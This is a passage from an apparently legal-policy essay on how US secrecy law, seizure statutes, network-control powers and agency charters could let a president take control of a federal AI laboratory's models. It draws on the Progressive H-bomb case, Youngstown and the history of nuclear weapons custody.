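This reasoning is too generous to the government. Warren gave much more weight to how terrible a nuclear war would be than to how likely the article was to bring one closer. A judge who reasoned that way could approve almost any ban if officials described an awful enough outcome. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice William Brennan would have required proof that publication "must inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause the disaster. Warren's finding that a country might build a bomb somewhat sooner falls well short of that standard.

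Before he issued the injunction, Warren offered the two sides a panel of five mediators, but the sides did not reach an agreement. In July the Supreme Court refused to speed up the magazine's appeal because the magazine had been slow to file papers. The secret information was already spreading by the time the appeals court heard arguments on September 13.

Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, had put much of the same information into an 18-page letter to three members of Congress and several newspapers. On September 15 the government obtained an order stopping a Berkeley student newspaper from printing the letter. The next day the *Madison Press Connection*, which was not among the letter's known recipients, published it in full. On September 17 the government gave up trying to block publication.

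The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only that the court dismissed the case on October 1. The government had dropped its suit, leaving nothing to decide, so no higher court reviewed Warren's ruling. *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November. Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that the opinion still provides precedent for classification decisions. Other judges can follow its reasoning, but a preliminary ruling by one trial judge does not bind them. Warren also did not directly discuss whether information can be born secret.

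The government also helped confirm what it wanted to hide when Defense Secretary Harold Brown affirmed, in a public statement to the court, that Morland had correctly described the bomb's basic principles. Four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator that the government was releasing classified information in the case, and the Energy Department classified their letter. The department declassified it the day before a House hearing on the subject in March 1980.

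At the hearing, Representative Paul McCloskey asked whether the threat of using the Act was a more important weapon than the Act itself. Eric Fygi, a lawyer for the Energy Department, answered, "That may very well be true in this case as in other cases." The government did not rule out prosecutions until September 1980. By then, the magazine's side had spent about $250,000 on legal fees.

### If the Laboratory's model designs a weapon

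Suppose the Laboratory trains a model to help with energy research, using public scientific literature and no secret documents. During a safety test, someone asks it about nuclear weapons, and it combines facts from scattered papers into a detailed design that looks workable. Nobody at the Laboratory wants to build a bomb.

A textbook explanation of fission would cause no trouble, because the government declassified that material long ago. A working weapon design that the government has not declassified would fit the definition of Restricted Data, which depends on the subject and not on who or what produced the information. An answer made entirely from public facts is a harder case. People would use such a model to combine scattered facts, and under the government's argument in *The Progressive*, the result could still be secret if nobody had put those facts together before.

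In *AI "Born Secret"?*, the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson see "a high chance" of liability even for answers that a model puts together from public sources. That seems too confident, because their prediction relies mainly on Warren's ruling. Justice Department and FBI officials told Congress in 1980 that they had little hope of convicting private citizens under the Act, because they would have to prove that the person intended to harm the country or had reason to believe the data would harm it. An injunction against releasing a model is much more likely than a prison sentence for its developer.

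Zhang and Henderson do identify a real danger in what AI companies have already said. Warren seemed to treat the magazine's "reason to believe" as proved once he had found the article dangerous. A court that did the same might cite a developer's own warnings, such as Anthropic's statement in October 2024 that models were getting closer to posing nuclear and other weapons risks. This would discourage developers from testing carefully and publishing their worries, because doing so would give the government better evidence than not testing at all.

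The Laboratory's scientists might not know whether they had a secret, because the weapon design the model produced could be wrong and checking it would take a weapons expert with a clearance. Energy Department rules in 1980 barred such experts from publicly confirming or denying that a published weapon design was accurate, because the answer could help someone build a weapon.

### Whether the weights could be secret

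Zhang and Henderson distinguish between models that anyone can download and models that people use only through a developer's servers. If users could retrieve weapon information from published weights, they think the weights, or at least the part that holds it, might be Restricted Data from the moment training put the information there. If the developer keeps the weights and can reliably filter answers, perhaps only the dangerous answers are secret.

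The Act's main criminal provision covers any document, instrument, appliance or information "involving or incorporating Restricted Data". A prosecutor could therefore argue that sending someone the weights discloses any Restricted Data inside them, much as sending a locked laptop to someone who has the password discloses its files.

The argument that a model's weights are Restricted Data is strongest if the model memorized a secret design during training, and much weaker if it learned enough physics to derive a design when asked. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information. The government classified his work but not Phillips himself, even though he had shown he could work out a design. If that ability made weights Restricted Data, every sufficiently capable model would qualify, including those built for medicine or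 teaching. Congress could hardly have intended that in 1954, and a court would have good reason to require clearer statutory language before accepting it.

But a developer cannot easily prove whether its model remembered a design or derived it, because the information is spread through billions of numerical weights. The Energy Department might reasonably ask the Laboratory to keep the weights private while experts investigated. The Laboratory could probably keep a version running for ordinary users if it added filters and kept the weights private. Complying would be harder if its charter required it to release the weights. A court would probably try to reconcile the two statutes by reading the duty to publish as excluding Restricted Data, unless Congress had clearly provided otherwise.

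### Weapons security without an emergency

Once the Energy Department treated the weights as Restricted Data, the Laboratory would have to move them to secure computers and keep uncleared engineers away from them. Its foreign researchers would almost certainly lose access, because the Act allows exchanges with other nations only under formal agreements. The cloud company would need approved facilities and cleared staff to keep hosting the model.

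The president would not have to declare an emergency for this secrecy to apply, and Congress would not get to vote on it. The 1998 rule requiring a personal decision by the Energy Secretary would probably not protect the Laboratory, because the rule covers privately produced information and the Laboratory's contractor works with federal money. The firewall might not help, because keeping a weapon design secret is not weapons work.

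Under the access rules, a cleared military officer with a relevant job might be able to see the model's dangerous answers while the civilian scientists who built it could not. That makes sense for a warhead blueprint, but it would be strange for a general scientific model whose weights happened to contain the same information. The Atomic Energy Act has separate clauses on transfers to the military, but the access rules could produce this outcome without them.

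The Laboratory could have a similar problem even if its model refused every question about bombs. If the model found a cheaper way to enrich uranium for power plants, it would have produced information about special nuclear material, as the developers of SILEX did. The contractor might have a duty to report the invention, and publishing it could be a crime, even if the purpose was to contribute to clean energy.

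Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and testing guidance, especially for downloadable models and for systems that can do scientific research on their own. They argue that informal talks with officials may work for a few large companies but not for smaller developers. They also warn that the Atomic Energy Act may override state laws on nuclear risks from AI, such as parts of SB 1047, a bill California's legislature passed in 2024. If so, states may not be able to settle these questions themselves.

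Clear federal rules would help the Laboratory too. Its staff could agree in advance with the Energy Department on who tests a model's nuclear knowledge, where the answers go and when the model may return to ordinary use. Without such an agreement, a routine safety test could close the project for months while officials argued about a single answer.

### What the category does not cover

The Restricted Data category does not give the government general power over AI. It does not cover a method for training models faster, a chip design or a model's skill at hacking, however useful the military might find them. It does not cover information about biological weapons either. Even in the nuclear field, the definition of an atomic weapon excludes a missile or aircraft that carries the weapon and can be separated from it.

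The Energy Department could stop the Laboratory from sharing a weapon design, but the Act's secrecy rules would not let officials order its scientists to improve the design or hand the whole program to the Pentagon. For most of the Laboratory's research, secrecy orders and export controls would be a bigger concern than these rules.

### A born secret category for AI

Congress could change this by creating a similar category for AI itself, such as one covering all data on how to train the most capable models. By Quist's account, Congress had created such an information-control program only for atomic energy. But extending it to another field is not far-fetched. In a 1979 brief to Warren, the Federation of American Scientists suggested that genetic engineering might one day produce discoveries too dangerous to publish.

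Supporters of a born secret category for AI could reasonably argue that it would take effect faster than ordinary classification. Officials can classify a discovery only after they learn of it, and a private researcher might post a dangerous training method online within hours of finding it. A born secret rule would legally bar the researcher from publishing the method before anyone in Washington knew about it. Even a temporary lead can matter, as it did when German scientists missed the value of graphite. A civilian agency could run the system, which would ease some of the worry about military control.

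AI research, however, is much harder to restrict than the Manhattan Project was. In 1946 the government had a near monopoly on atomic research and bomb materials. Private companies and universities in many countries now do much of the work on AI, and they publish a lot of it. McMahon's committee could not separate basic science from weapons technology even in a field the government controlled, and Congress would find it harder to separate a dangerous advance in AI from better statistics or faster software.

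Secrecy also slowed the civilian nuclear industry. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told Congress in 1957 that outsiders dared not publish anything "except what they know to be stale", because only a few officials knew for certain what was declassified. A similar category for AI would leave the Laboratory with the same uncertainty every day. It would also be a poor defense against independent discovery, as Hansen's letter showed. Zhang and Henderson ask whether governments should rely less on restricting information and more on later barriers to its use. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty already does this for nuclear weapons by monitoring materials instead of ideas.

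A category covering AI research in general would be a mistake, because it would reach nearly everything the Laboratory did and careful people would be the first to obey it. There is a better case for a narrow category, if Congress limited it to a specific kind of dangerous information, such as a tested method for making a pathogen deadlier, and required a senior civilian official to decide personally and quickly. The same rule could then apply whether a person or a model had produced the information.

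Any such category would also need an end date. While Congress was revising the Atomic Energy Act, a clause in a House bill would have ended the secrecy of Restricted Data after three years unless officials specifically found that it was still necessary, but Congress left the clause out. In 1979, the Energy Department reviewed 25 patent applications from the Manhattan Project and kept all of them secret.

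## Seizing plants, networks and patents

Secrecy and export rules limit who can see the Laboratory's work. A president might have to seize property to take control of the computers and software behind it. The leading precedent is Truman's failed seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War.

### The steel seizure of 1952

In late 1951 the steelworkers' union was ready to strike over a new contract. Truman sent the dispute to the federal Wage Stabilization Board, and the steelworkers kept working while the board prepared terms. The union accepted the terms, the companies rejected them, and the union called a strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills.

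Little changed inside the steel mills after the government seized them. According to the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Commerce Secretary Sawyer called on the companies' presidents to serve as operating managers for the United States, and Truman's order let the companies keep paying dividends. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The Court ruled for them, 6–3, on June 2, almost eight weeks after the seizure.

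Truman had passed over three other legal routes, including the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which would have let him ask a court to delay the strike for 80 days. The American Institute in Taiwan's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v Sawyer (1952)*, a short history from the unofficial US embassy there, attributes his refusal to his earlier opposition to the Act. His lawyers argued that the board had already postponed the strike by 99 days.

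Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 let President Truman seize a plant that failed to fill a compulsory military order, but he would have had to place the order first. The Defense Production Act then had a title that allowed the government to requisition property, but his lawyers called its seizure procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Levin (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* that this title lapsed on June 30, 1953. Today's Act does not let the president take a company's plant.

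Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Congress had considered giving presidents this power in 1947 but decided against it. Black also wrote that the president's command of the armed forces did not extend to keeping factories open during a labor dispute, which he called "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities."

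The justices in the majority differed on emergency power. Justice Harold Burton left open cases of "imminent invasion or threatened attack", and Justice Tom Clark thought a president has extensive power in a grave emergency if Congress has laid down no procedure for it. The three dissenters would have upheld the seizure, citing sworn statements about military need, including one that 84% of the output of certain alloy steel went into military goods. Five of the nine justices therefore either accepted an emergency power to seize property without a statute or left room for one, and a president's lawyers would cite all five in a severe enough crisis.

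### Jackson's three categories

Later courts have relied less on Black's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* than on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence, in which he sorted presidential acts by what Congress had said about them.

A president has the most power when he acts with Congress's authorization, express or implied. If the Pentagon placed a rated order with the Laboratory's cloud company, a court would start from a strong presumption that the order was valid.

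When Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the president can rely only on his own constitutional powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight" and thought events would matter more there than abstract theory. Suppose hackers took over a commercial AI model and used it to shut down power stations, and the president sent soldiers to disconnect the data center. If no statute covered the situation, a judge might well let the order stand for the few hours that it mattered.

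The president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. An order to train a targeting model at the Laboratory, despite the firewall, would normally fall into this category. To win, the president would have to claim preclusive power by showing that Congress had no right to control the matter. Jackson also put the steel seizure in this category, because Congress had passed three laws on taking industrial property and Truman had followed none of them.

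Jackson had been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general in June 1941, when Roosevelt seized an aircraft plant in California. Truman's lawyers cited that seizure as a precedent, but Jackson thought the two cases were too different. He also suspected that the Constitution's drafters had left out a general emergency power because they feared such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

A seizure law still in force could move an override of the Laboratory's charter from Jackson's weakest category to his strongest. Government lawyers would argue that Congress had authorized the seizure, the Laboratory's lawyers would argue that the charter forbade it, and a court would decide which statute controlled.

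### Seizure laws still in force

The Senate committee that surveyed emergency powers in the 1970s wrote that these powers let a president "seize property" and "organize and control the means of production". The individual laws are narrower than this description suggests. For example, Morales-Doyle (2026) argues in *Trump Can’t Use Emergency Powers to Interfere with Elections* that declaring a national emergency would not let a president seize voting machines.

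Three of the surviving laws concern factories and similar plants:

- Section 18 of the Selective Service Act is now in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 3816*. In peace or war, it lets the president order "articles or materials" for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program from any company able to make them. If the company refuses or fails to deliver, he can take over its plant, mine or other facility. No president appears to have done so under the 1948 law.
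- The industrial mobilization law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 4882*, was section 2538 until Congress renumbered it. It applies in war or "when war is imminent". After a refusal, the president can take a plant that makes arms or military supplies, or that could readily switch to making them. In 1918 the Army took over the gunmaker Smith & Wesson under a forerunner of this law, after the company rejected a labor board's ruling.
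- The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 82* applies only in time of war. It covers factories equipped to produce ships or war material for the Navy, and it counts aircraft as ships.

All three were last prominent during the Gulf War. The Defense Production Act lapsed in October 1990, and Congress did not revive it until August 1991, after the war had ended. In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush signed *Executive Order 12742*. It let department heads place compulsory orders under these laws instead, "except for the taking authority", meaning the power to seize plants, which Bush kept for himself.

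A president could do the same if the Defense Production Act expired again. The Laboratory's cloud company would then not face new rated orders for computing time, but chipmakers could still have to fill orders for military chips.

None of the three laws fits a data center well. Section 18 covers "articles or materials", but rented computing is a service. The government could call a trained model an article, but in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade statute meant physical things and excluded digital files. The Title 10 law covers manufacturing plants. The government could argue that computing is a modern military supply, and a judge might agree in wartime, although the text favors the opposite reading.

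Section 18 is also slow for orders above $25 million. The president must notify the armed services committees and wait through 60 days of a congressional session, during which either house may veto the order. *INS v. Chadha* almost certainly invalidates that veto, but the waiting period may still apply.

Condemnation, in which the government goes to court to take property for public use and pays the owner, is the most common method. An agency needs a statute that lets it acquire the kind of property it wants, and most such statutes concern land. Under 10 U.S.C. 2663, the military departments can condemn land for purposes that include munitions plants. In war, or when war is imminent, they can take possession as soon as they file the case. If a court accepted that a data center served one of the listed purposes, the Pentagon could get the land and building, perhaps only for a few years. The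 servers inside would be harder to get because they are movable property.

### Control of the network

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606*, has separate rules for radio and wire communications. The president may close a radio station or let any government department control it after proclaiming a national emergency or a "state of public peril or disaster". To control wire communications, he must proclaim a war or threat of war involving the United States, and his control ends no later than six months after the war or threat ends. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) omits this distinction and describes the whole section as available in wartime or a national emergency.

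The distinction matters to the Laboratory because most of its internet traffic would travel by cable. The existing emergency over malicious cyber activity would not be enough to close that connection, but a president could proclaim a threat of war, which the Act does not define. The Laboratory's satellite links would be easier to close.

Congress added the wire clause to section 706 in January 1942, with telephones and telegrams in mind. The Communications Act defines wire communication broadly enough to include signals sent by cable and the equipment used to send them, so a fiber-optic line probably qualifies. The government could plausibly use the clause to take control of the data center's connection, but it would have a weaker claim to the processors that train a model, since they don't carry messages for anyone.

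Three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt issued an order on the use and control of radio stations, which Truman revoked in 1947. In an early opinion, the Justice Department concluded that the president could take over every U.S. radio station or just stop particular messages from leaving the country. No president is known to have used the wire clause against the internet.

Presidents have delegated much of their section 706 authority to the director of the White House science office, who can use it once the president has made the required proclamation. The director is usually also the president's science adviser, who has general leadership of the Genesis Mission. In a crisis, one person could therefore have a say over both a federal AI program and the cables that connect it to its users.

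### Orders drafted in advance

The White House keeps draft orders, known as presidential emergency action documents, ready for a president to sign in a catastrophe. They began under President Dwight Eisenhower as preparation for a nuclear attack. The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President’s Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) reports that none has leaked and no president has declassified or used one. Official reports from the 1960s described drafts that would let a president detain "dangerous persons", censor the news and suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court.

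The best recent evidence comes from the George W. Bush administration, which reviewed the documents in 2004, 2006 and 2008. Its presidential library gave the Brennan Center more than 500 pages about those reviews and withheld another 6,000. At least one draft order was meant to carry out section 706, and the administration seems to have added three more on the same subject. A National Security Council official noted that the section was "very broad". Another draft apparently concerned habeas corpus. By 2008 there were 56 documents, eight more than before. The released pages contain no sign that anyone had consulted Congress.

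Files from other presidential libraries suggest that this planning is routine. The George H.W. Bush Library (2018) lists draft directives for various possible events, and the Clinton Library (2025) lists a summary of the president's emergency powers and a folder on legal authorities for the Y2K computer problem. These files are too old to show whether anyone has since drafted an order about AI.

A draft order lets a president act before a judge can respond, but it gives him no new legal power. If section 706 does not cover the Laboratory's computers, signing the order will not change that. Acting before a court can rule matters more for software than it did for steel. The steel companies got their mills back after eight weeks. Officials who entered a data center with a signed order could copy a model's weights in an afternoon, and a court that ruled against them eight weeks later could never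 be sure it had recovered every copy.

### Patents, copyrights and trade secrets

The government can use a patented invention without seizing the patent, even when there is no emergency. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, an owner whose patent the government uses without permission can sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims, but cannot get an injunction to stop the use. The same rule protects a contractor that uses the invention for the government and with the government's consent. The possibility of such use can also help officials negotiate. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer cut the drug's price by almost half.

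The Pentagon might not have to pay for the Laboratory's own inventions. The government's usual license to a contractor's patents is free, and it lets other companies use the inventions on the government's behalf. A weapons company could therefore use the Laboratory's training method in a Pentagon project without paying a fee. The firewall would not prevent this if it restricted only the Laboratory's own actions.

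Section 1498 has a similar rule for copyrights, which would cover the code that a developer's engineers wrote. It is unclear whether copyright protects weights, because a training process produces them rather than a person. The government's bigger problem is getting a copy of the weights, because patents are public but most developers of leading models keep their weights on their own servers as a trade secret. Section 1498 does not cover trade secrets as such, and it does not require anyone to hand over files.

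In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so the government may owe compensation for using or disclosing them. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency confidential test data in order to sell pesticides. The agency could use the data to evaluate competitors' products and could disclose some of it to the public.

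Monsanto's claim depended on the law in force when it submitted its data. From 1972 to 1978, the pesticide law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so Monsanto could seek payment if the agency violated that guarantee. It had no such claim for data it submitted before or after those years.

This would matter to a developer that voluntarily gave officials its weights for safety testing. If the officials promised in writing to use the weights only for testing and the military then used them for something else, the developer would have a good claim for compensation. Without a written promise, it might have no claim.

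### The price of a seizure

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts will generally not stop a seizure if Congress has authorized it and the owner can sue for payment afterwards. The Court refused to block the pesticide law in *Monsanto* for this reason. The steel companies got an injunction because no law authorized Truman's seizure. The justices also doubted that the companies could recover compensation for an unlawful taking, and thought the companies' losses would be hard to measure.

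Compensation for a seizure can be large. During the Second World War, the Army took over a commercial laundry in Omaha for more than three years, leaving the company no other way to serve its customers. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the company could claim for damage to its customer base as well as for the use of its plant. A cloud company whose facilities were seized would make a similar claim, and its business would be worth far more.

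But even a large bill might not deter a president. A permanent appropriation called the Judgment Fund pays most court awards against the government, so Congress might not have to vote on the money. The case could also take years, leaving a later administration to deal with the result.

The cloud company's customers would probably get no compensation. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output for the year, and a firm with a contract to buy some of that steel below the market price lost the deal. The Supreme Court ruled in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) that the government owed the firm nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. The Laboratory's claim would be even weaker because, as a federal agency, it has no private property for the Fifth Amendment to protect.

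The government can also acquire property by agreement, as with the equity stakes in AI companies discussed in 2026, but owners can refuse such a deal.

### The people who run the machines

A seizure order can put an official in charge of a data center, but it cannot compel the engineers to work there. Section 18 leaves state and federal employment standards in force at a seized plant, and none of the seizure laws conscripts workers. Jackson wrote that, without support of law, the military has no prerogative "to seize persons or property" because they are important to it. The president could not draft the researchers without a new act of Congress, because the general power to induct people into the armed forces expired in 1973, but he could call up any who were already reservists.

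Truman's seizure kept the steel mills running because the workers and managers stayed on the job. The workers had accepted the board's terms. After the Court ruled against the seizure, they went on strike for 53 days.

The government might keep more of the Laboratory's staff by changing the contractor. If the government already owned the site, the Laboratory's head could replace the contractor with a company that had defense experience, without seizing anything. When a new operator took over Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2006, most of the staff transferred to it and kept their jobs. But Los Alamos was already a weapons laboratory and remained one. Researchers who had joined a civilian program might be much less willing to stay.

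They would be hard to replace. Perhaps a few dozen people would know why an earlier training run had failed or which data had damaged a model, and they would not have written all of it down. AI systems that can do more of this engineering will make such people easier to replace, but the Pentagon would still need someone who could judge the work.

Running a model that the Laboratory had already finished would take far fewer people. A small team hired elsewhere could do it with the weights and enough chips, which makes the weights the easiest part of the program to divert. Because the Laboratory is a federal agency and owns the weights, the president could obtain them without a seizure law or compensation if an official were willing to break the charter by handing over a copy.

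## Emergency clauses inside civilian agencies' own statutes

An official who gave the Laboratory's weights to the Pentagon would break the charter only if the charter forbade it. Congress has often written civilian charters that permit something similar. Some let the military take over people or equipment in wartime, others require only an emergency, and a few let the president act at his own discretion. A president with such a clause does not need to argue that an older law overrides the charter, because the charter already permits the action.

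### Delivery to the military at any time

The Atomic Energy Commission, the usual example of civilian control over a dangerous technology, was never kept separate from military work. Its civilian leaders ran the program that built the country's nuclear weapons, and they had custody of the bombs. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the commission peaceful aims, such as raising the standard of living, but ranked them all below the "paramount objective" of defense and security.

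Congress had rejected a bill that would have let serving officers sit on the agency's board and manage its daily work, but it still gave the military several ways to influence the Commission. The director of the Division of Military Application had to be a member of the armed forces. The Commission had to keep a Military Liaison Committee informed about anything the committee considered relevant to military uses. If the committee objected to a decision, the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy could take the dispute to the president, who had the final say.

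Section 6 of the 1946 Act let the president order the Commission "from time to time" to hand nuclear material or weapons to the military, for whatever use he thought national defense required. He could also authorize the armed forces to make their own atomic weapons. He did not have to declare an emergency or ask Congress, and the Act set no date for returning the material or weapons.

Congress kept this power, with one new limit, in section 91 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which is still in the U.S. Code and now applies to the Energy Department. The president can authorize the Defense Department to make weapons or military reactors, but not to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, except as a by-product of running those reactors. The military therefore still depends on a civilian department for its main supply of bomb material.

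If the Laboratory's charter copied section 91, the president could order it to deliver a finished model to the Pentagon without declaring an emergency. A limit like the one from 1954 might let the military run and adapt that model while leaving the training of new models to the Laboratory. But a trained model is much more useful without its maker than a reactor is without fuel, so the limit would give the Laboratory less bargaining power than it gave the Commission.

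### How the military got the bombs

The Commission took over the stockpile from the Army in the last weeks of 1946, and the armed forces soon began asking for it back. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) describes the dispute. In November 1947 General Brereton, who chaired the liaison committee, told the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, that the forces needed "actual custody of the completed weapons" to be ready to use them. Lilienthal thought only the president could authorize the change.

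The Commission's best argument was a technical one from Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, who said that the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain and that skilled civilians who inspected them could also find ways to improve them. General Kenneth Nichols, who led the armed forces' atomic weapons unit, replied that a weapon would be reliable only if the men who used it in battle had already handled, assembled and repaired it.

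This defense weakened as the military trained its own technicians at Sandia Base in New Mexico. In May 1948 Donald Carpenter, the liaison committee's new civilian chairman, concluded that the technicians could do everything except the inspections meant to improve the weapons. He asked Nichols to draft a joint recommendation to transfer custody. Truman refused that July and left the bombs with the Commission. According to a CrimeReads account of his nuclear policy, without custody the military in practice had no access to the bombs.

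Truman began to relent during the Korean War. A short history that Belk, a White House aide, sent to President John F. Kennedy's national security adviser in 1961 describes the main steps (*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*). In August 1950 some non-nuclear bomb parts went to bases in Britain. On April 6, 1951, Truman authorized another transfer, but the government has redacted its details from the published copy. Historians generally describe it as a transfer of nuclear components for nine bombs to the Air Force. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, called it the "end of the Commission's civilian responsibility" for part of the war reserve.

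The emergency that Truman had declared in December 1950 was in force at the time, but he did not need it because Section 6 would have allowed the same order in peacetime.

Eisenhower moved much faster, and in June 1953 he authorized the transfer of enough nuclear components to match the other weapon parts the military already held. By October 1954 the Pentagon's requests would have given it about 45% of the stockpile. The Commission agreed to transfer custody of ordinary atomic weapons but opposed transferring thermonuclear ones, and in August 1955 Eisenhower told it to keep custody of the most powerful weapons at military bases. That was a real concession, but an agreement in June 1956 let the Commission appoint military officers as its "custodians", so civilian custody of those bombs could mean that an officer held them on the Commission's behalf.

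By fiscal year 1961, less than 10% of the stockpile remained under the Commission's control. The 1961 history condenses a longer paper from the Commission's chairman. Belk thought the Commission was using it to argue for keeping custody, so it may make the military's gains look more alarming than they were. But the Department of Defense, which had the opposite interest, also says military custody spread until, in about 1959, it covered all weapons at Army, Navy and Air Force storage sites.

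The Commission lost its independent check on the weapons, but some civilian control remained through the president. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a history website entry, distinguishes custody, meaning physical access, from permission to use a weapon. Presidents gave the military custody but kept authority over use, which they could delegate.

That distinction would protect the Laboratory less. A president can reserve the decision to drop a bomb for himself because it is rare and momentous, but he could hardly approve each of the thousands of tasks an AI model might do for the military in a day. Once the Pentagon had a copy of the weights, control over their use would depend mostly on its own rules.

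### When Congress has to act first

The 1954 Act sets a much stricter condition for taking over private nuclear plants. Section 108, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency*, applies only when "the Congress declares that a state of war or national emergency exists". The agency that licenses reactors, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can then suspend licenses, take back nuclear material or order a plant to operate. It can enter the plant to do so but must pay just compensation for any damage this causes.

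A presidential declaration of emergency is not enough to trigger this power, and Congress has not declared war since 1942. The power was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026, under the title *Suspension and operation in war or national emergency*.

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the government can take over a power company's reactor only if Congress makes a declaration and the owner is paid. Requiring a declaration by Congress is unusual. In an earlier guide to emergency powers, the Brennan Center counted 123 that might become available when a president declares a national emergency and only 13 that depend on a declaration by Congress. The Act gives the civilian weapons program less protection than it gives reactor owners, since moving a bomb from the Energy Department to the Air Force requires only the president's order. Congress may have worried more about property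 than about which part of the government held the weapons.

A clause like section 108 would protect the Laboratory's charter far better than one like section 91, because no president could trigger it by citing the existing cyber emergency. Congress would have to vote to declare an emergency, rather than needing two-thirds of each house to end one.

### NASA and the president's power to sort the work

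In the National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958, Congress put NASA, a civilian agency, in charge of the government's space activities, except those "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons systems, military operations or national defense. The Defense Department runs those. The president decides which agency is responsible for a given activity, whether or not there is an emergency.

Unlike section 91, the clause sends military work to another agency instead of ordering NASA to deliver something. That offers some protection to a civilian program. If the president decided that a satellite was mainly for defense, the Pentagon would become responsible for it, and NASA's other missions could stay civilian. But the clause gives NASA no way to contest the president's decision.

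In practice, early decisions often favored NASA. Eisenhower moved the Army's Jet Propulsion Laboratory to NASA in December 1958 and much of Wernher von Braun's rocket team in 1960. Presidents also let the military develop its own space programs. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson approved an Air Force space station, the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, but the government cancelled it in 1969 before any astronauts flew on it.

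The civilian-military division has never kept NASA out of military work entirely. The 1958 Act listed sharing discoveries of military value with defense agencies among NASA's aims. In January 1985 the space shuttle *Discovery* carried a secret payload on a mission dedicated to the Defense Department, and no president had to invoke an emergency power to allow it.

The words "primarily associated" would be a problem for the Laboratory because one AI model can help doctors, find software flaws and plan air strikes, while a rocket's purpose may be fairly clear from its payload. A president could call almost any advanced model defense work if its military uses seemed important enough. The clause would do less damage if it transferred only responsibility for new military projects and left the Laboratory its existing staff, computers and model weights.

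### The Federal Aviation Administration in wartime

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs civilian air traffic control, has a transfer clause that applies only in war. Under 49 U.S.C. 40107, if "war occurs", the president may by executive order move any of the agency's duties, powers, activities or facilities to the Secretary of Defense, and may transfer property, records and employees with them. The clause does not specify whether Congress must have declared the war, how long the transfer lasts or how the FAA gets anything back.

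Congress may not have expected the clause to last. The original 1958 version covered a war that broke out before Congress passed further legislation on the subject. Congress never passed that legislation, and when it reorganized the transportation laws in 1994, it dropped the reference to it as obsolete, which made the clause permanent.

No president appears to have used the clause, but in July 1964 Johnson ordered officials to prepare for the FAA's "probable transfer" to the Defense Department in the event of war. Under his *Executive Order 11161*, the FAA would remain intact as an adjunct of the department. Its administrator would answer to the Defense Secretary, who could put operational units directly under military commanders.

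Johnson also told officials to arrange for the FAA to meet essential defense needs during "any period of national emergency short of war". He limited these arrangements to what the law permitted and did not claim a power to transfer the agency without a war. But planning for lesser emergencies had started from a clause that Congress had confined to war.

The U.S. Code's *Emergency powers* is a narrower provision that lets a military authority exempt its own aircraft from air traffic rules when it decides that a military emergency or urgent necessity makes this essential. The authority must notify the FAA as early as practicable. Controllers still work for the FAA, a civilian agency, and military commanders gain no authority over them.

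If Congress copied the FAA's wartime clause for the Laboratory, the president could transfer its data centers and models to the Pentagon. He could also transfer its "officers and employees," but these would be mostly administrators because the private contractor employs most of the researchers. The Pentagon could still use a finished model without the researchers, though it could not run an air traffic system without controllers.

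### Turning health officers into soldiers

The Public Health Service has a corps of uniformed doctors, nurses and other health officers who normally work for civilian agencies. The corps is the most useful wartime example because presidents twice made it part of the military, and both times it eventually returned to civilian status by law. *Militarization of the PHS Commissioned Corps* (Parascandola, 2001), a short history by the Service's historian, gives the dates.

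A 1902 law let the president "utilize" the Public Health Service in actual or threatened war, as long as he did not impair the work Congress had created it to do. On April 3, 1917, three days before the United States entered the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson used this law to make the Service part of the military forces. In October 1921 the Attorney General decided that Wilson had gone too far, because a president could use the Service in a war but only Congress could convert a civilian force into a military one.

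This opinion is good evidence that the wording of a clause matters, but it came almost three years after the fighting ended, too late to affect how anyone used the health officers during the war.

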